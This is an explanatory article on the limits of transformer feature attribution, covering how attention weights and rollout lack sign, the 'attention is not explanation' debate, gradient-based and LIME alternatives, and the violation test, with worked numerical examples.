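# Limits of transformer explanations: missing signs in attention, lost relevance, and instability under covariate shift

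## How attention and feature attribution work

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each technique scores every part of the input by its share in that output. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models and many image classifiers, the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words) or small square patches of an image. People usually view the scores as a heatmap over the text or image. For example, a hospital clerk who receives a suggested diagnosis code can check which words of the discharge note received the highest scores.

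Attention weights, the most popular source of heatmaps, have no sign, so they cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass scores backward through the network, and these scores can be lost in certain layers. Explanations can also change when the inputs no longer resemble the training data.

### One input through a transformer

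*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. The sizes below are those of the paper's base model, but the example task is to label a film review, "a moving, superb but slow film", as positive or negative.

The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a learned vector of 512 entries, called an embedding, for each one. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and found that learned position vectors worked about as well.

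The sum, $x_i$ for position $i$, enters the first layer. There the model multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Queries and keys settle how much each position reads from each other position; the value vector is the content that a position passes on. For every pair of positions the layer computes a score and then applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

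$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are shares, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position $i$ receives $z_i$, the weighted sum of the value vectors. The weights are never negative, but the entries of a value vector can be positive or negative.

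Each attention layer in the base model runs eight such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and uses vectors of length 64. The layer joins the eight results and multiplies them by another learned matrix, the output projection. It then adds its original input (the residual connection) and normalises the sum. This normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Many later models normalise before each layer instead of after it.

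A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 2,048 entries, sets the negative ones to zero and maps the result back to 512. After another residual connection and LayerNorm, the output goes into the next layer. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, has six layers.

Classifiers often add an extra token, CLS, to gather information about the whole text. A linear map turns the token's final vector into one number per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Most attribution methods try to explain the logit of one chosen class.

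### Where the scores come from

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a model $f$ maps an input $x$ with $d$ features to a single number $f(x)$. An attribution is a vector $\phi(f, x)$ of $d$ scores that divides the credit or blame for that number among the features. The definition does not specify how to divide it, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every method relies on assumptions to do so. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

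Attention maps take the least extra computation of any explanation, since the model has already computed the weights. For a text classifier, people commonly take the last layer's weights, average them over heads and look at how much the CLS token attends to each position. But by the last layer each position holds a mixture of many tokens, so a large weight on the position of "superb" doesn't necessarily mean the word "superb" contributed much.

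Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the attention matrix $W$ of each layer over heads and mix it with the identity matrix $I$, to allow for the residual connection. Then they multiply across layers:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

In an example with two tokens and two layers, the first position in layer 1 attends to the tokens with weights (0.8, 0.2) and the second with (0.4, 0.6); in layer 2 the weights are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). Averaging each attention matrix with the identity gives rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) for layer 1, and (0.6, 0.4) for the first position in layer 2. The first position's rollout on the second token is then $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.38$, compared with a raw attention weight of 0.8 in the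 last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema compared raw attention with rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token with an "unknown" marker, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and correlated those changes with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer, where little information has mixed between tokens, reached 0.69. Rollout's gain was much smaller on a sentiment model, where they compared the scores with gradients and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

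Rollout also omits the value vectors and the feed-forward network, and it gives the residual connection half the weight regardless of the vectors' sizes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of exactly how the model's hidden states change. Raw attention weights call for similar caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that forbid a model to use a given word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed.

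Gradients are a second source. The derivative of the output with respect to a feature states how fast the output would change if the feature changed slightly. As Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, the first saliency maps plotted this derivative for every pixel, and later variants combined it with the input itself. Gradient × input multiplies each input by its derivative:

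$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A token's gradient × input score is the sum of the products over all the entries of its embedding. In the linear model $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ with input (1, 2), the gradient is (3, −2) and gradient × input is (3, −4). The gradient × input values add up to the output, −1, and give the second feature the larger influence. In a deep network, the derivative holds only near the current input, so the products need not add up to the output.

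The remaining approach is to remove a feature and run the model again. Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and uses the change in output as that feature's score. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires one extra run per feature, and the user must choose between deleting the word, masking it, and replacing it with a neutral word.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

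A heatmap can look convincing but misrepresent how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. Its example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. The generator's output may persuade people, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the other model made its decision. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

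Comparing highlighted words with the words a human would highlight therefore tests only plausibility. To test faithfulness, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two measures based on removing words in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets with human-marked evidence. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after deleting the highlighted words. A large fall suggests that the model relied on them. Sufficiency measures how much of the prediction remains after deleting everything except the highlighted words.

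| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 |
| Without "superb" | 0.70 |
| Without "moving" | 0.75 |
| Without "slow" | 0.96 |
| Without "superb" and "moving" | 0.35 |
| Only "superb" and "moving" | 0.94 |

The leave-one-out scores are 0.20 for "superb", 0.15 for "moving" and −0.06 for "slow". Suppose an explanation highlights "superb" and "moving". Its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Its sufficiency, the probability lost when only the highlighted words remain, is 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04. Lower is better, so the two words are enough to support the prediction. Deleting both words lowers the probability by 0.55, more than the 0.35 total from deleting each separately. This happens because either word can partly substitute for the other, and because a probability near 1 changes little until much of the evidence is removed. Leave-one-out misses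 this effect because it deletes only one word at a time.

DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that these are the best possible measures. One problem is that a review with words deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change in output can come from how unusual the text is. Inputs can also drift away from the training data without any deletions. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a model might learn to recognise ripe tomatoes from photographs taken at noon and then be used on photographs taken at dusk. The new photographs are darker, but the same tomatoes are ripe.

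### The dispute over attention as explanation

By the late 2010s, researchers routinely presented attention heatmaps as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly on bidirectional LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. These older networks read a text word by word in both directions. Jain and Wallace did not test transformers.

They first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as gradients and leave-one-out do, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leave-one-out. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the agreement with gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Replacing the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately raised the IMDB figure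 for gradients to about 0.65. This suggests that the agreement was low because the LSTM mixes information between words, so its state at a given word already includes information about the neighbouring words.

The researchers then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within a small tolerance, and they frequently found some. In one negative review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was", but the prediction was 0.01 with both. A diabetes task was an exception, because a few words decided the positive cases and moving attention away from them did change the output.

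Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second experiment. They pointed out that a trained component computes the attention weights, so weights that a search makes up for one text do not belong to any model that could have produced them. They also argued that attention may provide *an* explanation, even if it is not the only one.

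Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests gave mixed results. On two news datasets, a model with uniform attention did almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets could not settle whether attention explains predictions. They then trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights were closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's were. Finally, they used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, uniform weights gave 0.863, and the imitating models' weights gave 0.700. The learned weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. The results don't show that the original model used those words in that proportion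 for a particular review, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advised caution to anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

Later work also weakened the evidence from the first experiment. Chaszczewicz notes an objection by Neely and colleagues that attribution methods generally agree poorly with one another, so disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), a joint retrospective, Jain and Wiegreffe, who had taken opposite sides of the debate, agreed that the answer depends on the dataset and the model, and that attention in LSTMs can be faithful under certain conditions. They were less hopeful about transformers, where a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers and 40 heads produces about 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens.

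In transformers, too, different attention weights can give exactly the same head output. Naim and Asher (2024) show in *On explaining with attention matrices* that this can happen once the input has more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, where $d_v$ is the length of the head's value vectors. There are then more weights than constraints on them, so the weights can be changed by amounts that sum to zero and leave the weighted sum of values the same. If the changes are small enough, every weight stays positive. With value vectors of length 64, this applies to any input of at least 66 tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the model's own queries and keys may not be able to produce the adjusted weights.

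The 2019 dispute was thus mostly about magnitude (whether large weights mark important words) and uniqueness (whether other weights could have given the same output). The experiments could not address sign, because Jain and Wallace took the absolute value of each gradient and measured leave-one-out changes with a distance that cannot be negative. In the film review, "slow" lowered the probability of "positive" by 0.06, but their comparison would have treated it the same as a word that raised the probability by 0.06.

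## Why attention weights do not show direction

An attention head uses two things from each token: an attention weight and a value vector. A heatmap shows only the weight. To see what this leaves out, take a review classifier with one head and a linear readout, a learned vector $u$ that turns the head's output into a score $f$. A score above zero means "positive" and a score below zero means "negative". If $p_i$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$, then

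$$f = u \cdot \sum_i p_i v_i = \sum_i p_i \,(u \cdot v_i)$$

Token $i$ contributes $p_i (u \cdot v_i)$ to the score, where $p_i$ is its attention weight and $u \cdot v_i$ is its readout value. Softmax weights are never negative, so the sign of the contribution comes entirely from the readout value, which the attention map does not show.

| Token | Attention weight | Readout value | Contribution | Contribution with all values reversed |
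|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| horrible | 0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| service | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The score is −0.3, so the model labels the review negative. The last column shows the result of multiplying the matrix that produces the value vectors by −1. The label becomes positive, but the weights stay at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 because queries and keys come from other matrices. The heatmaps are therefore identical, and no method that uses only the attention weights can distinguish the two models.

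Readers of a heatmap often guess the sign themselves. In the negative film review from Jain and Wallace, the map highlighted "waste", and readers will assume it counted against the film. They may be right, but the assumption comes from their knowledge of the word. The direction is much harder to guess for a patch of an image, or for a word like "unpredictable", which is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car.

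A sign also needs a reference point. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines it relative to the prediction, so a feature supports the prediction if its weight has the same sign. "Horrible" therefore supports the prediction, because its weight and the prediction are both negative (−0.9 and −0.3). The same word is evidence against the "positive" label.

Nor is a token's contribution the same as the effect of deleting it. After a deletion, the softmax shares out the deleted token's weight among the remaining tokens. Writing $r_i$ for the readout value $u \cdot v_i$, and assuming that nothing else changes, the leave-one-out score is

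$$f - f_{\text{without } i} = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}\,(r_i - f)$$

This gives about +0.99 for "good", −1.8 for "horrible" and +0.03 for "service". "Service" contributes nothing but has a slightly positive effect, because removing it gives the other two words larger shares and lowers the score. A token raises the score if its readout value is above the current score and lowers it if the value is below. For example, a word with a readout value of +1 would raise this review's score but lower that of a review already at +1.5.

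*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) uses the same averaging to prove a more general result, that a single-layer transformer cannot match a model that adds a fixed score per word, except in trivial cases. Leaving position vectors aside, a head gives the same output for one "good" as for two or three, whereas the additive model's output would double or triple. So there is more than one reasonable definition of a token's effect, but both definitions used here need the readout values.

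### Rollout, head averages and vector norms

Attention rollout only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so its results are never negative. Attention flow, a second method from Abnar and Zuidema, treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. These amounts cannot be negative either.

In one of their examples, "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, their verb-number model correctly predicted a singular verb. Changing "article" to "articles" changed the prediction to plural. Rollout gave relatively high weights to both "article" and "systems". The first noun is singular and the second is plural, so they support opposite predictions, but the rollout map cannot show this.

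Rollout can also lose the differences between positions in how they weight the input tokens. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* measures this loss with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix. In the two-token rollout example from the previous section, the coefficient is 0.7 after one layer and 0.21 after two. When it is close to zero, every position has nearly the same weights over the input tokens. The paper found that this contraction toward shared weights grew stronger with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements.

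Averaging over heads causes a different problem, because two heads can attend to the same word and have opposite effects on it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The head's main role is to make a word less likely when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's impact. Suppose that such a head and a head that copies words both put a weight of 0.5 on the same word, and that the first lowers the word's logit by 1 while the second raises it by 1. The averaged map would show 0.5 for that word, even though the two heads have no net effect on its logit.

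In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pass each value vector through the output projection, multiply it by its attention weight and measure the length (norm) of the result. In BERT, a widely used language encoder, separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage, receive very high attention weights. But their projected value vectors tend to be short, so they add little to the output. Across 992 Wikipedia sequences, the rank correlation between these tokens' attention weights and their vector lengths before weighting was −0.69. Common words also get shorter vectors in BERT, but not lower attention weights.

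But a vector and its negative have the same length, so reversing the value vectors leaves the norm-based map unchanged too. If the readout direction were the only dimension in the three-token example, the map would show 0.6, 0.9 and 0, which are the right magnitudes without the signs. With more dimensions, the magnitudes can also be wrong, since a long vector at right angles to $u$ adds nothing to the score. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore classes both raw attention and norm weighting as "single-polarity" methods.

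### One map for every class

A classifier with several classes has a separate readout vector $u_c$ for each class $c$. The contributions $p_i (u_c \cdot v_i)$ therefore differ between classes, even though the attention weights $p_i$ are the same. Suppose the review model has a second output that scores whether a review is about staff. "Service" has an attention weight of 0.1 for both outputs. It might have a readout value of +5 for the staff output and contribute +0.5 to that score, while still contributing nothing to the sentiment score.

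*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) observes that, in practice, many computer vision methods return the same visualization whichever class the user asks about, even when the image contains several objects.

*AtMan* (2023) tried to adapt rollout to models that generate text. It appended the answer to the prompt and counted only the attention from the answer's tokens. The resulting map depends on the supplied answer but still ignores the probabilities the model assigns. On a set of photographs, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for AtMan's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, the figures were 23.1 and 73.7. Ignoring the output may explain only part of these gaps. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for encoders, and in this test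 large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches, possibly because each position in a generative model can attend only to earlier ones.

### Attention with negative weights

If non-negative weights are the problem, an obvious remedy is to allow negative ones. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, did this with a mechanism called Cog Attention, which they designed to make models more capable. With $s_{ij}$ now standing for the plain product of query and key, it replaces the softmax with

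$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{sign}(s_{ij})\,\frac{e^{|s_{ij}|}}{\sum_m e^{|s_{im}|}}$$

The absolute values of the weights add up to one, but each weight can have either sign.

The researchers trained two language models with 141 million parameters, one with softmax attention and one with Cog attention. They tested both on 100 passages in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must complete the text with the recipient's name. In the softmax model, an important head worked by elimination. It attended strongly to the giver's name and made the model less likely to choose it. Since the head's weights could not be negative, it also made the model somewhat less likely to choose the recipient's name. The corresponding Cog head put negative weights on the giver's name and very small weights on the recipient's.

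These weights still do not give a signed explanation, because the value vectors also have signs. In the three-token example, if the weight of "horrible" is changed to −0.6 and its readout value to +1.5, its contribution is still −0.9 and the score is still −0.3. Reversing all the value vectors again changes the score to +0.3 but leaves the attention map, including its minus sign, unchanged.

A negative weight reliably indicates suppression only if the head otherwise copies what it attends to. Lv and colleagues measured this tendency on a scale from −1 (the head deletes what it attends to) to +1 (it copies it). The softmax head scored −0.95 and the Cog head 0.78, so the sign of the weight is a reasonable guide for this Cog head. But the value and output matrices determine the tendency, and another head could have learned the reverse. Even in this Cog head, the weight on the recipient's name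 had a correlation of only 0.13 with how far the head's output pointed towards that name. Lv and colleagues see this as good news because it suggests that the head no longer damages the right answer, but it is also a reason to be cautious about using the weights as an explanation.

### Attention, gradients and LIME on the same model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for several explanations of a small sentiment classifier that has a single attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear readout. They compared attention weights, combined across heads by mean or maximum, with gradients and with LIME. LIME hides random subsets of the words, records the model's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's score is its coefficient in that linear model.

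With one head, and with $s_t$ again the attention score before the softmax, their result for the gradient gives this formula for gradient × input:

$$\phi_t = p_t\,\big[\,r_t + s_t\,(r_t - f)\,\big]$$

The first term inside the brackets is the effect through the value vector. The second appears because changing a token's embedding also changes its key, and therefore how much attention it receives. For LIME, the coefficient is approximately

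$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(p_t r_t - p_h r_h\big)$$

where $h$ stands for the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. Both formulas contain $p_t r_t$, the signed contribution from the start of this section. The attention-based explanation consists of $p_t$ alone. If a token's readout value is zero, as for "service", later processing cancels whatever attention it received. LIME with a neutral placeholder then gives it a score of about zero, but the attention map still shows a positive weight.

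In one example review, every method rated "questionable" as highly important, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. The two attention maps ranked "popular" first. But using gradients doesn't guarantee a sign, because researchers often report the length of each token's gradient, which is never negative.

The formula also shows that gradient × input can get the sign wrong. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so in the three-token example, scores of 1.1, 1.8 and 0 produce the same rounded weights and the same output as −1, −0.3 and −2.1. Gradient × input gives "good" about +1.36 with the first set of scores and −0.09 with the second, although the word contributes +0.6 in both cases and deleting it would lower the model's score by 0.99. LIME's scores depend on the placeholder, so a word whose weighted value matches the placeholder's gets a score near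 zero, whatever it contributes.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. Their argument is based on which parts of the model enter each formula. That is enough to show that attention weights lack a sign, but it doesn't establish how accurate gradients and LIME are in practice. The model they analyze has no residual connections or feed-forward network. Their LIME approximation assumes long documents in which no word repeats, although it also matched LIME's output well on real reviews with repeated words. The researchers warn that approximation errors could accumulate across layers in deeper models.

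### Attention as a record of where the model read

Given these limits, the best argument for attention maps is the narrower claim that they record where the model read. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout stays closer to the model's internal routing than an explanation computed afterwards from gradients, because the attention matrices are part of the computation that carries information from the image patches to the CLS token. It also notes that rollout does not separate one class from another. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) likewise argues that an explanation should draw on mechanisms central to the architecture, but accepts that attention weights do not directly determine contributions to the output.

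The narrower claim is partly right in the one-head model, where the size of a token's contribution can't exceed its weight times the largest absolute readout value. With a weight of 0.01 and readout values between -2 and 2, a token contributes at most 0.02 in either direction. A low weight can therefore rule out a large contribution, but a token with a high weight may still contribute little, as BERT's separator tokens show. In a deep model, even a low weight doesn't rule out a large contribution, because information from the token can also arrive through other positions that attended to it in earlier layers.

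Whether attention weights are enough without a sign depends on the question. Someone who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the scan can learn something from heavy attention to that corner, even without knowing whether the label raised or lowered the classifier's score. But a loan applicant who asks what counted against her needs the sign to tell which inputs hurt her application and which helped it.

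Two refinements of attention also fail to show direction. Naim and Asher's "efficient attention" projects the weights to remove an ambiguity in ordinary attention, where different weights can give the same output. They prove that the result is still a probability distribution, so it has no negative entries. Eggen and colleagues multiply attention by the gradient for a chosen class, which makes the map depend on the class, but they set negative gradients to zero. In the three-token example, "good" would score 0.6, while "horrible" and "service" would both score zero.

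### Three meanings of "association"

People often describe a highlighted word as "associated" with the output. This can mean that the word raised or lowered this review's score, that the model has learned to treat the word as a sign of a bad review, or that reviews containing the word actually tend to be bad.

A signed attribution shows only a word's effect on the model's output for one review. Finding out what the model has learned about the word requires testing it in many reviews, because its effect in each one depends on the other words. No attribution can establish how the word correlates with the true labels in the data, because an attribution describes the model's response to an input and does not use those labels.

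An input's attribution can even have the opposite sign from its correlation with the quantity being predicted. Suppose a model estimates the weight of a parcel's contents by subtracting the weight of the box from the total. The weight of the box correctly gets a negative attribution. But heavy goods usually travel in heavy boxes, so the weights of the box and the contents are positively correlated in the data.

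The age-prediction study in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* compared rankings of the same variables from three methods: principal component analysis, which describes how the inputs vary; rollout; and a gradient-based attribution method. The rollout and attribution rankings shared some of the top variables but agreed only weakly overall. The paper does not treat this as a failure of any method, since the methods measure different things. None of the three methods measures how strongly a variable correlates with age, which would require comparing the measurements with the participants' recorded ages.

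## How often attention gets the direction wrong, and what gradients restore

Liu and colleagues measured how often the word with the most attention supports the prediction. If it nearly always did, the missing sign would matter little. They argue that a faithful explanation must give each feature a score whose size matches the feature's importance and whose sign matches the direction of its effect. Existing tests examined only size, so Liu and colleagues designed one for sign.

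### The violation test

For each prediction, the test finds the feature $x^*$ whose score has the largest absolute value, removes it, and records how the model's confidence $C$ in its original prediction changes:

$$\Delta C = C(x) - C(x \text{ without } x^*)$$

If $\Delta C$ is positive, the model is less confident without the feature, so the feature was supporting the prediction. A violation occurs when $\Delta C$ and the feature's score have opposite signs, and the violation ratio is the share of examples with a violation. Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention produces a violation whenever removing the most attended feature makes the model more confident.

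For example, take the three-token review from the previous section and raise the readout value of "good" from +2 to +4. The contributions of "good", "horrible" and "service" are now +1.2, −0.9 and 0, so the score is +0.3 and the model predicts "positive". "Horrible" still has the largest attention weight, 0.6. Deleting it raises the score to 3.0, which is a violation.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets covering six tasks, from sentiment analysis to answering questions about images. They removed features by deleting the token, zeroing the attention to it, or replacing it with a mask token (a vector of zeros for an image region), and averaged the results across the three methods. Of their eight models, four combine an LSTM or a convolutional network with a single attention mechanism, and two are older models for answering questions about images. Only VisualBERT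 and LXMERT are transformers, and they were tested only on answering questions about images, using two datasets.

| Method | Violation ratio, other attention models | Violation ratio, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention × vector norm | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.434 |
| Gradient × input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
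| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | not applicable | 0.212 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Attention × gradient multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and Generic Attention Explainability extends this product across layers. The two remaining methods use LRP scores, and their ratios on transformers were 0.461 and 0.265.

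On the two transformers, raw attention got the direction of the top feature wrong almost as often as random scores did. Gradient × input did slightly worse than random, although its scores have signs and it worked well on the simpler models. Results also varied within each group. Integrated gradients had a ratio of 4% on one of the older image-question models and 23% on a convolutional text model.

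The test ignores the size of the change, so a high ratio does not mean that the top feature strongly opposed the prediction. A fall in confidence of 0.001 counts as much as a fall of 0.5. If the top feature has almost no effect, as with BERT's separator tokens, the result is nearly random. The test also checks only one feature per example, so an explanation can pass with every other sign wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring confidence after a removal is a limitation, because the altered input may be unusual, and they used three kinds of removal for this reason.

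### Wrong sign or wrong feature

Raw attention can fail by giving an opposing feature a positive score or by ranking the wrong feature highest. To find out how much the gradient helps, Liu and colleagues multiplied the attention weights separately by the gradient's sign and by its magnitude.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | VQA 2.0 image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
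| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × magnitude of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Multiplying by the gradient's sign alone corrects the top feature's direction and keeps that feature at the top unless its gradient is zero. In the altered review, "horrible" changes from 0.6 to −0.6, which marks it as evidence against "positive". Multiplying by the sign roughly halved the violations on Yelp and cut them by about a third on the other two datasets.

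Multiplying by the magnitude alone leaves every score non-negative, so it can't mark any feature as opposing the prediction. It still reduced violations at least as much as multiplying by the sign did, and much more on AG News. It can do this only by changing which feature ranks first. In the altered review, "good" ranks first with a score of 1.2, and deleting it does lower the model's score. Much of raw attention's failure therefore comes from a poor choice of top feature. The magnitude results show that signs account for only part of the improvement, although Liu and colleagues present the comparison mainly as evidence that explanations need signs.

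The best ratios in this comparison are also much lower than those on transformers. Attention × gradient reached 0.06 on VQA 2.0 but averaged 0.287 on VisualBERT and LXMERT. Liu and colleagues suspected that depth was responsible. When they added layers to their LSTM and convolutional models, violations increased for almost every method on both Yelp and a second sentiment dataset. They did not vary the depth of a transformer, so applying this result to transformers is an extrapolation.

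### What the older measures missed

For LXMERT, Liu and colleagues compared groups of examples with different levels of violation. The groups scored almost the same on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two other common measures. These measures change many tokens at once. Comprehensiveness, for instance, averages the effects of deleting the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Features ranked just below the top one usually did support the prediction, so their effects could hide an error in the top feature.

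The averages for transformers can mislead someone choosing a method this way. Raw attention looks slightly more faithful than attention × gradient on comprehensiveness (0.136 against 0.127, where higher is better), but its violation ratio was worse (0.454 against 0.287). The measures don't always conflict. On the other models, attention × gradient beat raw attention on all five measures, and for transformers, Generic Attention Explainability had the best average on all five. The older measures can help identify a better choice of features, but they are little help in spotting a wrong direction in a particular example.

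### Why multiplying by the gradient recovers the sign

In the one-head model, the score is $f = \sum_i p_i (u \cdot v_i)$. Its derivative with respect to an attention weight is the readout value that the heatmap omits:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i} = u \cdot v_i, \qquad p_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i} = p_i (u \cdot v_i)$$

For the original three-token review, this returns the exact contributions of +0.6, −0.9 and 0. Reversing the value vectors reverses all the derivatives, so the method distinguishes the two models whose attention maps were identical. It also avoids the sign errors that gradient × input makes in this model, because the gradient stops at the attention weight and never reaches the token's key.

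Even an exact contribution can fail the violation test. Suppose a word has an attention weight of 0.7 and a readout value of +1, so it contributes +0.7 to a review's score of +1.5. Deleting the word redistributes its weight to words with higher readout values, and the score rises to about 2.7. If no other word contributes as much, the test counts a violation, although +0.7 is the correct share of the original score. Setting the word's attention to zero without redistributing it would lower the score by exactly 0.7. Some violations therefore occur because a word's contribution differs from the effect of deleting it.

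In a deeper model, the derivative is exact only for very small changes, because a large change in one attention weight can alter the attention weights and activations in every later layer.

### How Generic Attention Explainability removes suppression

To explain a whole transformer, a method has to combine many heads and layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, proposed a way to do this that also works for models combining text with images. Their method is known as Generic Attention Explainability, or GAE. For layers in which the tokens attend to one another, it computes

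$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

$A$ is a head's attention matrix, $\nabla A$ contains the derivatives of the chosen class's logit with respect to the entries of $A$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The plus sign replaces negative products with zero. $R$ starts as the identity matrix and accumulates relevance layer by layer, and its row for the CLS token gives the final scores. Unlike rollout, this method uses gradients, which make the map depend on the class and give each head its own influence.

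But the plus sign discards the direction that the gradient supplied and distorts the remaining scores. In the previous section's example, one head raises a word's logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Their signed average is 0, but GAE replaces −1 with 0 before averaging and reports 0.5. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, criticised rollout because it can give high scores where contributions should cancel. GAE prevents the same cancellation by removing negative products before averaging.

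GAE nevertheless had the lowest violation ratio on transformers. Since its scores are never negative, it must have done this by choosing top features that did support the prediction. It is therefore a reasonable way to find the main evidence for a class. A user could look for evidence against the class by running GAE again on the negative of the logit. In the one-head model, the two maps together recover all the signed contributions. With several heads or layers, each map would still omit cancellations.

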